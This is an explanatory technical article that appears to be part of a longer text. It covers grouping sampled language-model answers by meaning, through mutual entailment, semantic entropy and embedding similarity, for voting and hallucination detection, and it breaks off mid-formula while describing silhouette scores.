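# Clustering free-text answers by meaning with entailment and embeddings

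## Why sampled answers must be grouped by meaning before they are counted

Clustering by meaning is a way to combine several answers that a language model has given to one question. A language model generates each piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers ask the question ten or forty times, count the answers as votes, and take the most common one as the reply. The size of its lead is a rough sign of how far to trust it. Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but sentences with the same content rarely match word for word, so a procedure must first determine which answers mean the same thing.

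### How one question gets several answers

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the software should always pick the most likely token; at higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less likely ones. An early pick can affect everything after it. An answer that opens with "It's" has to continue differently from one that opens with "Paris", even if both name the same city.

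In practice, even temperature 0 does not make the output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size varies with traffic and affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding errors. When the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model, it got 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Some users also cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any setting but the default, according to LiteLLM's programmers' guide *Claude Fable 5.1*.

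### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variation into a method. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sampled 40 such solutions to each problem, read off whatever followed the words "The answer is", and returned the final answer that occurred most often. In symbols, given final answers a₁, …, aₘ, self-consistency returns the answer a that maximises

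Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th answer matches a and 0 if it does not. The reasoning itself drops out of the count.

One of Wang and colleagues' problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When the model took the most likely token at every step, it answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer more than faulty reasoning does. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, choosing the most common sampled answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to its solution, adjusted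 for length, did no better (74.1%).

Strong newer models gain less from voting. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question on six short-answer benchmarks. Voting raised average accuracy from 64.3% to 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 81.4% to 82.7% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats self-consistency as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made by repeated random sampling) of the model's distribution over final answers. If a model has a 60% chance of answering 25, the share of samples that answer 25 approaches 60% as more are drawn. With enough samples, the vote therefore picks the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. On GSM8K, however, Wang and colleagues found a high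 correlation between accuracy and the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, and they proposed low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

### Where exact matching breaks

All of this relies on testing whether aᵢ = a. Wang and colleagues limited their method to answers from a fixed set, but said it could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

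When a model is asked for the capital of France, a program that compares strings treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as three different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with nearly the same three answers. Suppose that seven samples contain "Paris" twice, each of the longer versions once, and "Rome" three times. Exact matching returns Rome, by three votes to two, although four of the seven samples name Paris. It also makes the top answer's share of the samples unreliable as a measure of confidence. If a model gave the right city in seven different wordings, that share would be one in seven, the same as if it had named seven different cities.

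Standardising the strings before counting them helps with some answers. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, reduced each maths solution to its final boxed expression, or to its last number if it had no boxed expression, and put the result in a standard form before comparing. Explanations and advice have no short final answer to extract, so for those they had to compare whole responses. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), a method for general question answering, abandons majority voting on free text because exact matches are rare. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, show a question whose answer is a list of names. No two responses gave the same list, so each response had one vote, even though the same names kept appearing.

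Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that knowing which responses are correct is generally not enough to determine whether voting succeeds. If four of ten responses are correct, the correct answer wins by four votes to one when the six wrong responses all differ, but loses by six to four when they are all the same. Gui and colleagues derive their accuracy bounds for tasks in which all correct responses reduce to one standard answer. In free text, the four correct responses may be worded in four different ways, which would split their votes.

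### Sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation

Counting answers by meaning requires replacing the relation "is the same string as" with "means the same as". For the votes to add up, the new relation must be an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A), and transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C).

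Any relation with these properties sorts the answers into equivalence classes, so that each answer belongs to exactly one class and everything within a class is equivalent to everything else in it. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a class; "Rome" has its own. No vote goes missing and none counts twice. Transitivity also saves labour, because a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing class. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if they fall into two classes, 17 comparisons are enough. (Real procedures for judging sameness do not always respect transitivity, which causes trouble later.)

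Exact-match voting already groups answers before it counts them, because string identity is an equivalence relation, though a very fine one. On free text, almost all of its mistakes are false splits, which put answers with the same meaning in different groups. It almost never makes a false merge, which puts answers with different meanings in the same group. Any looser relation must risk some false merges to remove false splits.

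### Entailment, embeddings, entropy and AUROC

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but not the other way round. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, and mutual entailment is one possible definition of having the same meaning. "Paris" on its own asserts nothing and so entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "Paris is the capital of France".

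A natural language inference (NLI) model labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Given "Paris is the capital of France", it should label "Rome is the capital of France" a contradiction and "Paris has many museums" neutral.

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a text. Separate models called encoders produce embeddings, and their developers train them so that texts with similar content lie close together: "It's Paris" should land nearer to "Paris" than to "Try restarting the router". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

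cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, have a cosine of about 0.71.

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over the options, measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two into one meaning lowers it to 0.33, which better fits a model that gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy, and it is the best-studied use of the clusters.

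AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

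Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found that entropy computed over meanings had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token sequences alone. Both methods used sampled answers to the same questions, so this is fairly direct evidence that differences in wording were obscuring part of the signal.

### An equivalence judge, then an aggregation rule

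Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, observe that methods of this family share one template. An equivalence judge compares N answers in pairs and records its verdicts in an N-by-N table. An aggregation rule then reduces the table to a single result. They apply the template to confidence scores, but it fits voting equally well. In self-consistency, the judge checks whether two answers are identical strings, and the rule counts how many answers match.

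Some tasks supply a simple test of whether two answers are equivalent. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts multiple-choice responses as equivalent if they pick the same option, and maths responses if their final answers are mathematically equal, regardless of the reasoning. For computer programs, Chen and colleagues describe an established practice of running all the candidates on the same inputs and grouping those with the same outputs. A language model has to compare the answers only when no such test exists.

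Aggregation rules vary as much. Most begin by forming meaning clusters, groups of answers that the judge labels as having the same meaning. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) then uses cluster size in place of a majority vote. To produce a reply, a rule must also select a text from the chosen cluster. Ahmed and Elafifi return the member of the largest cluster that is closest on average to the rest. *GCoT-Decoding* sums the model's confidence in each answer within a cluster instead of counting the answers. To produce a confidence score, a rule may report the cluster share, which is the fraction of all samples in a given cluster, or the entropy over the clusters.

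Universal self-consistency, the method of Chen and colleagues, fits the template less neatly because it judges and aggregates in one step. It shows the model all its own responses in one prompt and asks for the most consistent one, which leaves no table to inspect. On the question about the list of names, the model sensibly picked the response whose entries recurred most often among the others. A method that counted only identical responses as the same could not have made that choice.

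### Four approaches, and where they part

There are four main ways to compare free-text answers. Mutual entailment counts two answers as the same if each entails the other, usually as judged by an NLI model. Embedding similarity turns each answer into a vector and groups nearby vectors. Judging relative to the question uses a language model, or an encoder that reads the question along with the answer, to decide whether two answers amount to the same reply. Graded similarity uses the table of similarities directly instead of forming separate clusters, so two answers can count as partly alike.

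The first disagreement is over what counts as "the same answer". Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which their method treated a launch on 1 October 1998 and a launch in 1998 as different answers and scored the model as uncertain, although the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question. In medicine, the level of detail can change the treatment. *Calibrated?* (2026) has a language model cluster medical answers under written rules, and acknowledges that several groupings may be valid depending on the level of abstraction. Its rules conflict when two answers recommend different drugs of the same class, because one rule tells the model to group answers that recommend the same drug class and another tells it to separate answers that recommend different drugs.

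Embeddings and NLI models also make different kinds of errors. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose sentence encoder still gave the contradictory pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which can lead to false merges. NLI models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the city, which leads to false splits.

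The effect of one such error depends on the count. In the seven-sample example, Paris leads Rome by four to three. A false split that separates one Paris answer from the others ties the vote, while a false merge of the two cities puts all seven samples in one cluster, so they appear to agree completely.

Even with perfect clusters, the largest one may not be the right one to return. Ahmed and Elafifi found that voting with three small models added 10 to 29 percentage points on a set of 50 maths problems. For open-ended text, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale, because almost all the samples fell into a single cluster and left few alternatives to choose from. A large cluster can also form around a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and they exclude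 mistakes that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time. If all seven samples repeat a common misconception, the cluster share and the entropy of zero are the same as if all seven were correct.

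## The case for mutual entailment

If two answers entail each other, they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they differ only in form. Kuhn and colleagues based their clustering method on this principle, treating two sentences as having the same meaning if a reader can infer each from the other. The designer doesn't need a full theory of meaning or a cut-off for how similar two texts must be. The method only requires judging, in each direction, whether one text follows from the other, which NLI models could already do.

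Mutual entailment is also an equivalence relation, as counting votes requires. Entailment in one direction is already reflexive, since every statement follows from itself, and transitive, since whatever follows from a consequence of A also follows from A. Testing both directions adds the symmetry. Nearness gives no such guarantee, because three points in a row can each lie close to the next while the two ends lie far apart. (A real NLI model makes mistakes, so its verdicts only approximate the relation, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that the clusters can then depend on the order of the answers.)

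### Roots in paraphrase research

The idea is much older than today's language models. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, describe paraphrasing as textual entailment in both directions. The earliest computational treatment they know of is Peter Culicover's from 1968, which aimed to retrieve passages that answer a question.

Their survey also gives the idea a logical form. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be logical formulas for the two texts, and let B stand for the knowledge that all speakers share. The texts are paraphrases if

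(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "logically entails". Take "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" and "The Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci". If B contains the rule that a painting is the work of whoever painted it, "painted" entails "is the work of". The reverse fails, because a work might be a sculpture or a symphony. Add to B that the Mona Lisa is a painting, and that whoever made a painting painted it, and the sentences become paraphrases. So the definition is exact only relative to a stock of background knowledge, and Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it may be unclear what belongs in the stock.

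Researchers on textual entailment use a softer test than logical proof. One text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. The result can depend on how the reader interprets an ambiguous word. "A bomb exploded near the French bank" entails that a bomb exploded near a building if "bank" means a financial institution, but not if it means a riverbank.

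The question supplies much of the context that sampled answers leave out. Kuhn and colleagues therefore require two answers to mean the same *as replies to the question*, so a bare "Paris" can entail a full sentence about the capital of France. The judge can still err when given the question. Farquhar and colleagues mention a case in which their system equated "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question asked which organ encephalitis inflames.

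### The clustering algorithm, step by step

The algorithm takes the sampled answers one at a time.

1. The first answer opens the first cluster.
2. For each later answer, the program goes through the existing clusters in turn and takes the first member of each as its representative.
3. It puts the question in front of the new answer and in front of the representative, then joins the two question-answer pairs into one input with a separator between them.
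4. The NLI model labels that input as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program swaps the pairs round and asks for a second label.
5. If both labels are entailment, the answer joins the cluster and the search stops. Otherwise the program moves on to the next cluster.
6. An answer that matches no representative opens a cluster of its own.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the same loop and explicitly includes the stop after the first match. To judge entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a compact language model already fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. They did no training themselves.

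Suppose the seven answers about France arrive in the order "Paris", "Rome", "It's Paris", "Rome", "France's capital is Paris", "Paris", "Rome". The first "Paris" starts a cluster and becomes its representative. "Rome" doesn't match it, so it starts a second cluster. "It's Paris" matches the first representative after one comparison. The next "Rome" needs two comparisons, because it is compared with "Paris" before the earlier "Rome". The whole run takes 8 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 21.

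With M answers and K final clusters, the i-th answer meets at most K representatives, and never more than i − 1. If the judge is consistent, the total is therefore at most

KM − K(K + 1)/2.

Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree, at most 30 if they form four clusters, and 45 if no two agree. Each comparison takes up to two labels. The number of labels therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers when there are only a few distinct meanings, and approaches growth with the square of that number only when nearly every answer has a new meaning.

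Kuhn and colleagues considered the computation needed to check entailment small, because one DeBERTa comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Judging entailment with a general-purpose language model takes more computation. In their post about the later study, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure, including sampling, takes about ten times the computation of a plain answer, and they suggest that about five samples are plenty.

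After clustering, a program can take a vote by counting the answers in each cluster and returning one from the largest. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to measure uncertainty instead, which requires one more calculation.

### From clusters to semantic entropy

A language model assigns each complete answer s to a question x a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

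p(s | x) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x).

The probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the answers that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over every s in c.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all meanings c.

Kuhn and colleagues set their example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" beside a case in which the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London". The probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both, so the entropy over strings, with natural logarithms, is the same:

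−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23 ≈ 0.94 (before rounding the terms).

With three cities, each answer has its own meaning and the semantic entropy is also 0.94. With two, the Paris answers merge and it falls to

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.09 + 0.23 ≈ 0.33.

String entropy cannot tell a model that wavers between two cities from a model that wavers between two ways of naming one.

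No program can list every possible answer, so it must estimate the sum from a sample. Kuhn and colleagues used the average −(1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ | x), where |C| is the number of clusters found, and described it as unbiased. An average of this kind is unbiased if it runs over random samples, because common meanings then turn up more often. As printed, however, it runs over distinct clusters and gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one. For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 it yields 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with

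SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x),

where they first rescale the cluster probabilities so that they sum to 1. They found that this gave much better results.

The rescaling is also needed because Farquhar and colleagues adjust for answer length. The probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, so it is tiny even when each token is likely. They therefore use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. This length normalisation can push the total for a cluster above 1, which would make the entropy formula meaningless without rescaling. They admit that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

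Discrete semantic entropy avoids token probabilities altogether. It replaces P(Cᵢ | x) with the cluster share, nᵢ/M, where nᵢ is the number of samples in the cluster:

SE(x) ≈ −Σ (nᵢ/M) log (nᵢ/M).

For the seven answers above, exact matching gives shares of 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7 and an entropy of 1.28. Clustering by meaning gives 4/7 and 3/7 and an entropy of 0.68, just below the maximum for two clusters, 0.69. The model still looks uncertain, but the score now reflects differences in meaning rather than wording. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose providers hide the probabilities. Hoche and colleagues call it cluster-assignment entropy. Some programs use logarithms to base 2, which multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking of questions unchanged.

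### The 2023 results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, which the model had to answer from memory, while CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage the model could read. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer scored above 0.3, based on the longest sequence of words the two share in the same order.

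With the 30-billion-parameter model and ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered wrongly; on CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Counting clusters without using probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

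These results support grouping answers by meaning, but they don't establish a large advantage. Length-normalised entropy over strings already scored 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA, so semantic entropy gained two or three points on TriviaQA and one or two on CoQA. When Kuhn and colleagues graded CoQA answers by exact match with the reference, the gap almost vanished (0.675 against 0.673). The advantage did grow with larger models and with more samples. More samples bring more paraphrases, which are wrongly counted as disagreement in a string-based score.

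The sampling temperature also mattered. A temperature of 0.5 worked best because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced less accurate answers. At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalised entropy outperformed semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues inspected the answers at a temperature of 1.5 and found many nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The NLI model could not group these reliably, since entailment assumes that an answer asserts something.

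The figures are now mainly of historical interest. OPT is an old and weak family of models, and Farquhar, Kuhn and their co-authors later found bugs in how the 2023 code handled tokens, which they say made the results much worse than they should have been.

### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test in *Nature* with better models, longer answers and a different judge. They set out to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model may sometimes correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C and at other times name KRAS G12D. These answers contradict each other but differ by only one character, so counting shared characters would be a poor guide to whether they agree. An entailment test instead checks whether one answer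 implies the other.

The study tested six models on five datasets, for 30 combinations. The models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one Mistral Instruct, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary maths problems (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each. The researchers withheld the supporting passages that some datasets provide, because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

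For each question, the model wrote ten answers at temperature 1, each a single brief sentence. The uncertainty score was computed from these ten answers. The model also wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, which was treated as its best answer. GPT-4 compared that answer with the reference to decide whether it was correct.

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection. The prompt contains the question and two possible answers, with an instruction to classify whether the first semantically entails the second as entailment, contradiction or neutral. As with the NLI model, the program tests each pair in both directions.

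| Uncertainty score | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over meaning clusters | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and judges whether a proposed answer is true, after labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Length-normalised entropy over token sequences | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state predicts whether the answer is correct | 0.687 |

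Semantic entropy leads naive entropy by about ten points, several times its lead in 2023. Its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Farquhar and colleagues give no standard errors for the overall averages because, they argue, the scores depend mostly on the choice of models and datasets. They point instead to the consistency across datasets.

The discrete version performed about as well as the version with token probabilities, which is good evidence that most of the signal lies in how the answers group. This matters for voting, which uses the same counts. The method also needed no labelled answers, whereas embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The AUROC counts every kind of wrong answer, including consistently repeated errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so the figures understate how well the method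 detects confabulations alone.

In one published example, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked which construction sector covers refineries and power plants. Its answers were worded differently but all named the industrial sector. Naive entropy flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not, because it groups answers by meaning. In another example, the same model was asked about the protein STARD10. One sample linked the protein to cell adhesion, another to meiotic recombination and a third to lipid metabolism, and both scores flagged the answer.

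The definition puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. One of the answers about refineries named the "heavy industrial sector". Strictly, "heavy industrial" entails "industrial" but not the reverse, so this answer should be in a separate cluster, but the judge grouped it with the others. The judge did separate two answers about a satellite television launch, one giving the exact date and the other only the year. The clusters therefore depend on how strictly the judge applies "entails".

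### Biographies and the looser rule

Mutual entailment is harder to apply to long texts than to single sentences. If a model writes a biography more than once, the second sentence may cover the subject's family in one version and career in another. Those sentences will not entail each other, even if the model can state both facts reliably. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by testing one claim at a time.

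The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 split the texts into 150 factual claims, and the researchers checked each by hand and found 45 of them false. For every claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then gave three new answers to each question without seeing the claim's sentence. The program clustered those three answers and the original claim, computed the discrete semantic entropy, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the entropy to its maximum.

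Four answers can produce only five different entropies, from 0 when they all agree to 1.39 when no two agree. Averaging over six questions makes the score less coarse.

For this experiment the researchers went back to DeBERTa to judge entailment, because it gave the best AUROC on their training data. DeBERTa misses more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they relaxed the rule. Under their "non-defeating" check, two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

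| Labels in the two directions | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | Same | Same |
| Entailment, neutral | Different | Same |
| Neutral, neutral | Different | Different |
| Contradiction in either direction | Different | Different |

The looser rule merges answers that differ only in detail, so "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" would share a cluster. It suits this experiment, in which the program compares a full claim with replies of a few words. However, the looser rule is not transitive, even with a perfect judge, so it loses the logical property that made mutual entailment attractive. For example, "in 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 3 March 1998", which contradict each other. The clusters therefore depend on which answer the program processes first.

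On the 150 claims, discrete semantic entropy separated true from false better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining claims were after the system discarded the most uncertain ones. Accuracy was higher with semantic entropy until the system had discarded a fifth of the claims, and slightly higher with P(True) after that. With 45 false claims, a small difference in either direction means little. Farquhar and colleagues name the generated questions as the main source of errors, since these sometimes missed the point of the claim.

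### The method in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the two-way test but changed the entailment model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, keeps the test and the entropy formula and changes only the model. *SENECA* (2026), which estimates entropy from small samples, puts the prompt before each response and uses DeBERTaV3, a newer model from the same family as the original. *SENECA* and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) both call the two-way requirement "strict entailment", which distinguishes it from looser variants. *MedHallu* (2025) uses the same test to group generated answers to medical questions.

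Semantic entropy still works on recent models. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) computed it over the pooled answers of several models, including versions of Gemma 4. On two question-answering datasets and three such groups of models, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84, much like the 2024 figures. On AmbigQA, a set of open-domain questions, the same score was no better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50.

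Some adaptations change the clustering rule as well as the judge. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests single claims against 25 fresh samples and clusters the samples by their NLI label toward the claim. This takes one label per sample and leaves at most three clusters (entails the claim, contradicts it, or is neutral), so samples with quite different meanings can share the neutral cluster.

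*VISTA* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about images, compares every pair of responses and links two responses if each entails the other. Each connected group of responses becomes a cluster, so the order of the answers no longer matters, but one mistaken link can join two groups. Its judge, a small Qwen3 model, is instructed to ignore differences in the level of detail and check whether one response's core claim covers the other's. This is a looser meaning of "entailment", so a date and a year could well count as the same answer even though the program still tests both directions.

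Two applications use the clusters for something other than spotting wrong answers. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) look for models that give suspiciously uniform replies on contested topics such as vaccination and immigration. They put 360 prompts to each of five models, drew six responses per prompt, and clustered them with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment judge. Their audit treats low entropy as a warning sign. It flags a model if its entropy is at most 0.3 and its main answer conflicts with those of at least 60% of the other models. With natural logarithms, a split of five responses to one gives an entropy of 0.45, so only six responses in a single cluster meet the entropy threshold. The audit found model-specific patterns in nine of twelve topics. It also uses entailment as a vote, since it takes each model's main answer from the largest cluster.

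*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures the diversity of claims in language models' output by counting clusters. Comparing every pair of claims is impractical, since 10,000 claims would need about 100 million one-way checks. The program therefore uses embeddings to find each claim's nearest neighbours and tests entailment only among those. With 20 neighbours per claim, the total would fall to 400,000 checks. A claim joins a cluster if it and at least one member entail each other, and a further step breaks up clusters that have grown too large. A language model rated the resulting clusters 4.17 out of 5 on average, and judged that 13.79% of the claims left out of a cluster should have been in it. Using embeddings to select the pairs keeps the precision of entailment with far fewer checks.

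For very short answers, however, entailment may not be worth using. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares methods that score a model's decision by how well other answers agree with it. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, it first counted answers as the same only if their strings matched after standardisation, then repeated the analysis with a small NLI model. Entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In a check of 200 pairs that the NLI model merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

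A result from one small judge does not overturn the gains on sentence-length answers, where exact matching would put nearly every sample in its own cluster. But the result makes sense for short answers. When an answer is a name or a date, standardising the string already removes most false splits, so an entailment model can fix little more and can still introduce false merges. Semantic entropy clearly beat naive entropy over token sequences in 2024, but a good string match is a stronger baseline and is the first comparison to run for short answers.

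## The case for embedding similarity

Comparing answers with embeddings takes less computation, because an NLI model must process answers in pairs, whereas an encoder processes each answer only once and comparing the resulting vectors takes only arithmetic. An encoder can also turn a whole solution or summary into one vector, while two long texts rarely entail each other. Finally, cosine similarity is a number rather than a label, so a designer can choose how close two answers must be to count as the same.

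### Twenty encodings or 380 entailment calls

Twenty answers form 190 pairs. Testing every pair for entailment in both directions takes 380 passes through an NLI model. Embedding the same answers takes 20 passes through an encoder, followed by 190 dot products. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, write the costs for n answers as roughly

n²·T_NLI for entailment and n·T_enc + n²·d for embeddings,

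where T_NLI and T_enc are the times for one pass and d is the length of a vector. Both costs contain n², but for embeddings it counts only dot products, which are far cheaper than passes through a model. Hoche and colleagues timed the comparison of 20 answers at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with an NLI model and about 0.03 seconds with a sentence encoder.

The figure of 380 calls assumes that the program fills in the whole table. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm compares each answer with one member of each cluster, so it needs at most 37 comparisons (74 calls) if the 20 answers have two meanings. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) also notes that most of the extra computation goes into sampling the answers. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer embeddings for ten or twenty short answers, but a much better one for hundreds. With 256 answers, a full table needs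 65,280 calls using entailment or 256 encodings using embeddings.

### From distances to clusters

The simplest way to turn similarities into clusters is to pick a cutoff τ, link any two answers whose cosine is at least τ, and treat each connected group as a cluster. Take five answers to the question about the capital of France, with similarities invented for the example:

| | It's Paris | France's capital is Paris | Rome | France's capital is Rome |
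|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| It's Paris | | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| France's capital is Paris | | | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Rome | | | | 0.80 |

Lowering the cutoff changes the clusters as follows:

| Cutoff | Clusters | Entropy over cluster shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | "Paris" with "It's Paris"; three answers on their own | 1.33 |
| 0.82 | All three Paris answers; each Rome answer on its own | 0.95 |
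| 0.79 | All three Paris answers; both Rome answers | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | All five answers together | 0 |

Only cutoffs above 0.76 and up to 0.80 give the right clusters. At a cutoff of 0.82, "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" share a cluster because "It's Paris" connects them, although their own similarity is only 0.78. At 0.75, the link between the two full sentences, which differ only in the city, merges all the answers into one cluster, so the model appears certain.

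Agglomerative clustering is less sensitive to a single link. It starts with every answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under average linkage, the closeness of two clusters is the average similarity over all pairs with one member in each. In the example, the three Paris answers merge first, and the two Rome answers merge at 0.80. The Paris and Rome clusters would merge only at 0.63, the average of their six cross-pairs, so the range of safe cutoffs is much wider.

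A program can also do without a cutoff and choose the number of clusters by silhouette score. For each answer, let a be its average distance (1 minus the cosine) from the rest of its cluster, and b its average distance from the nearest other cluster. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

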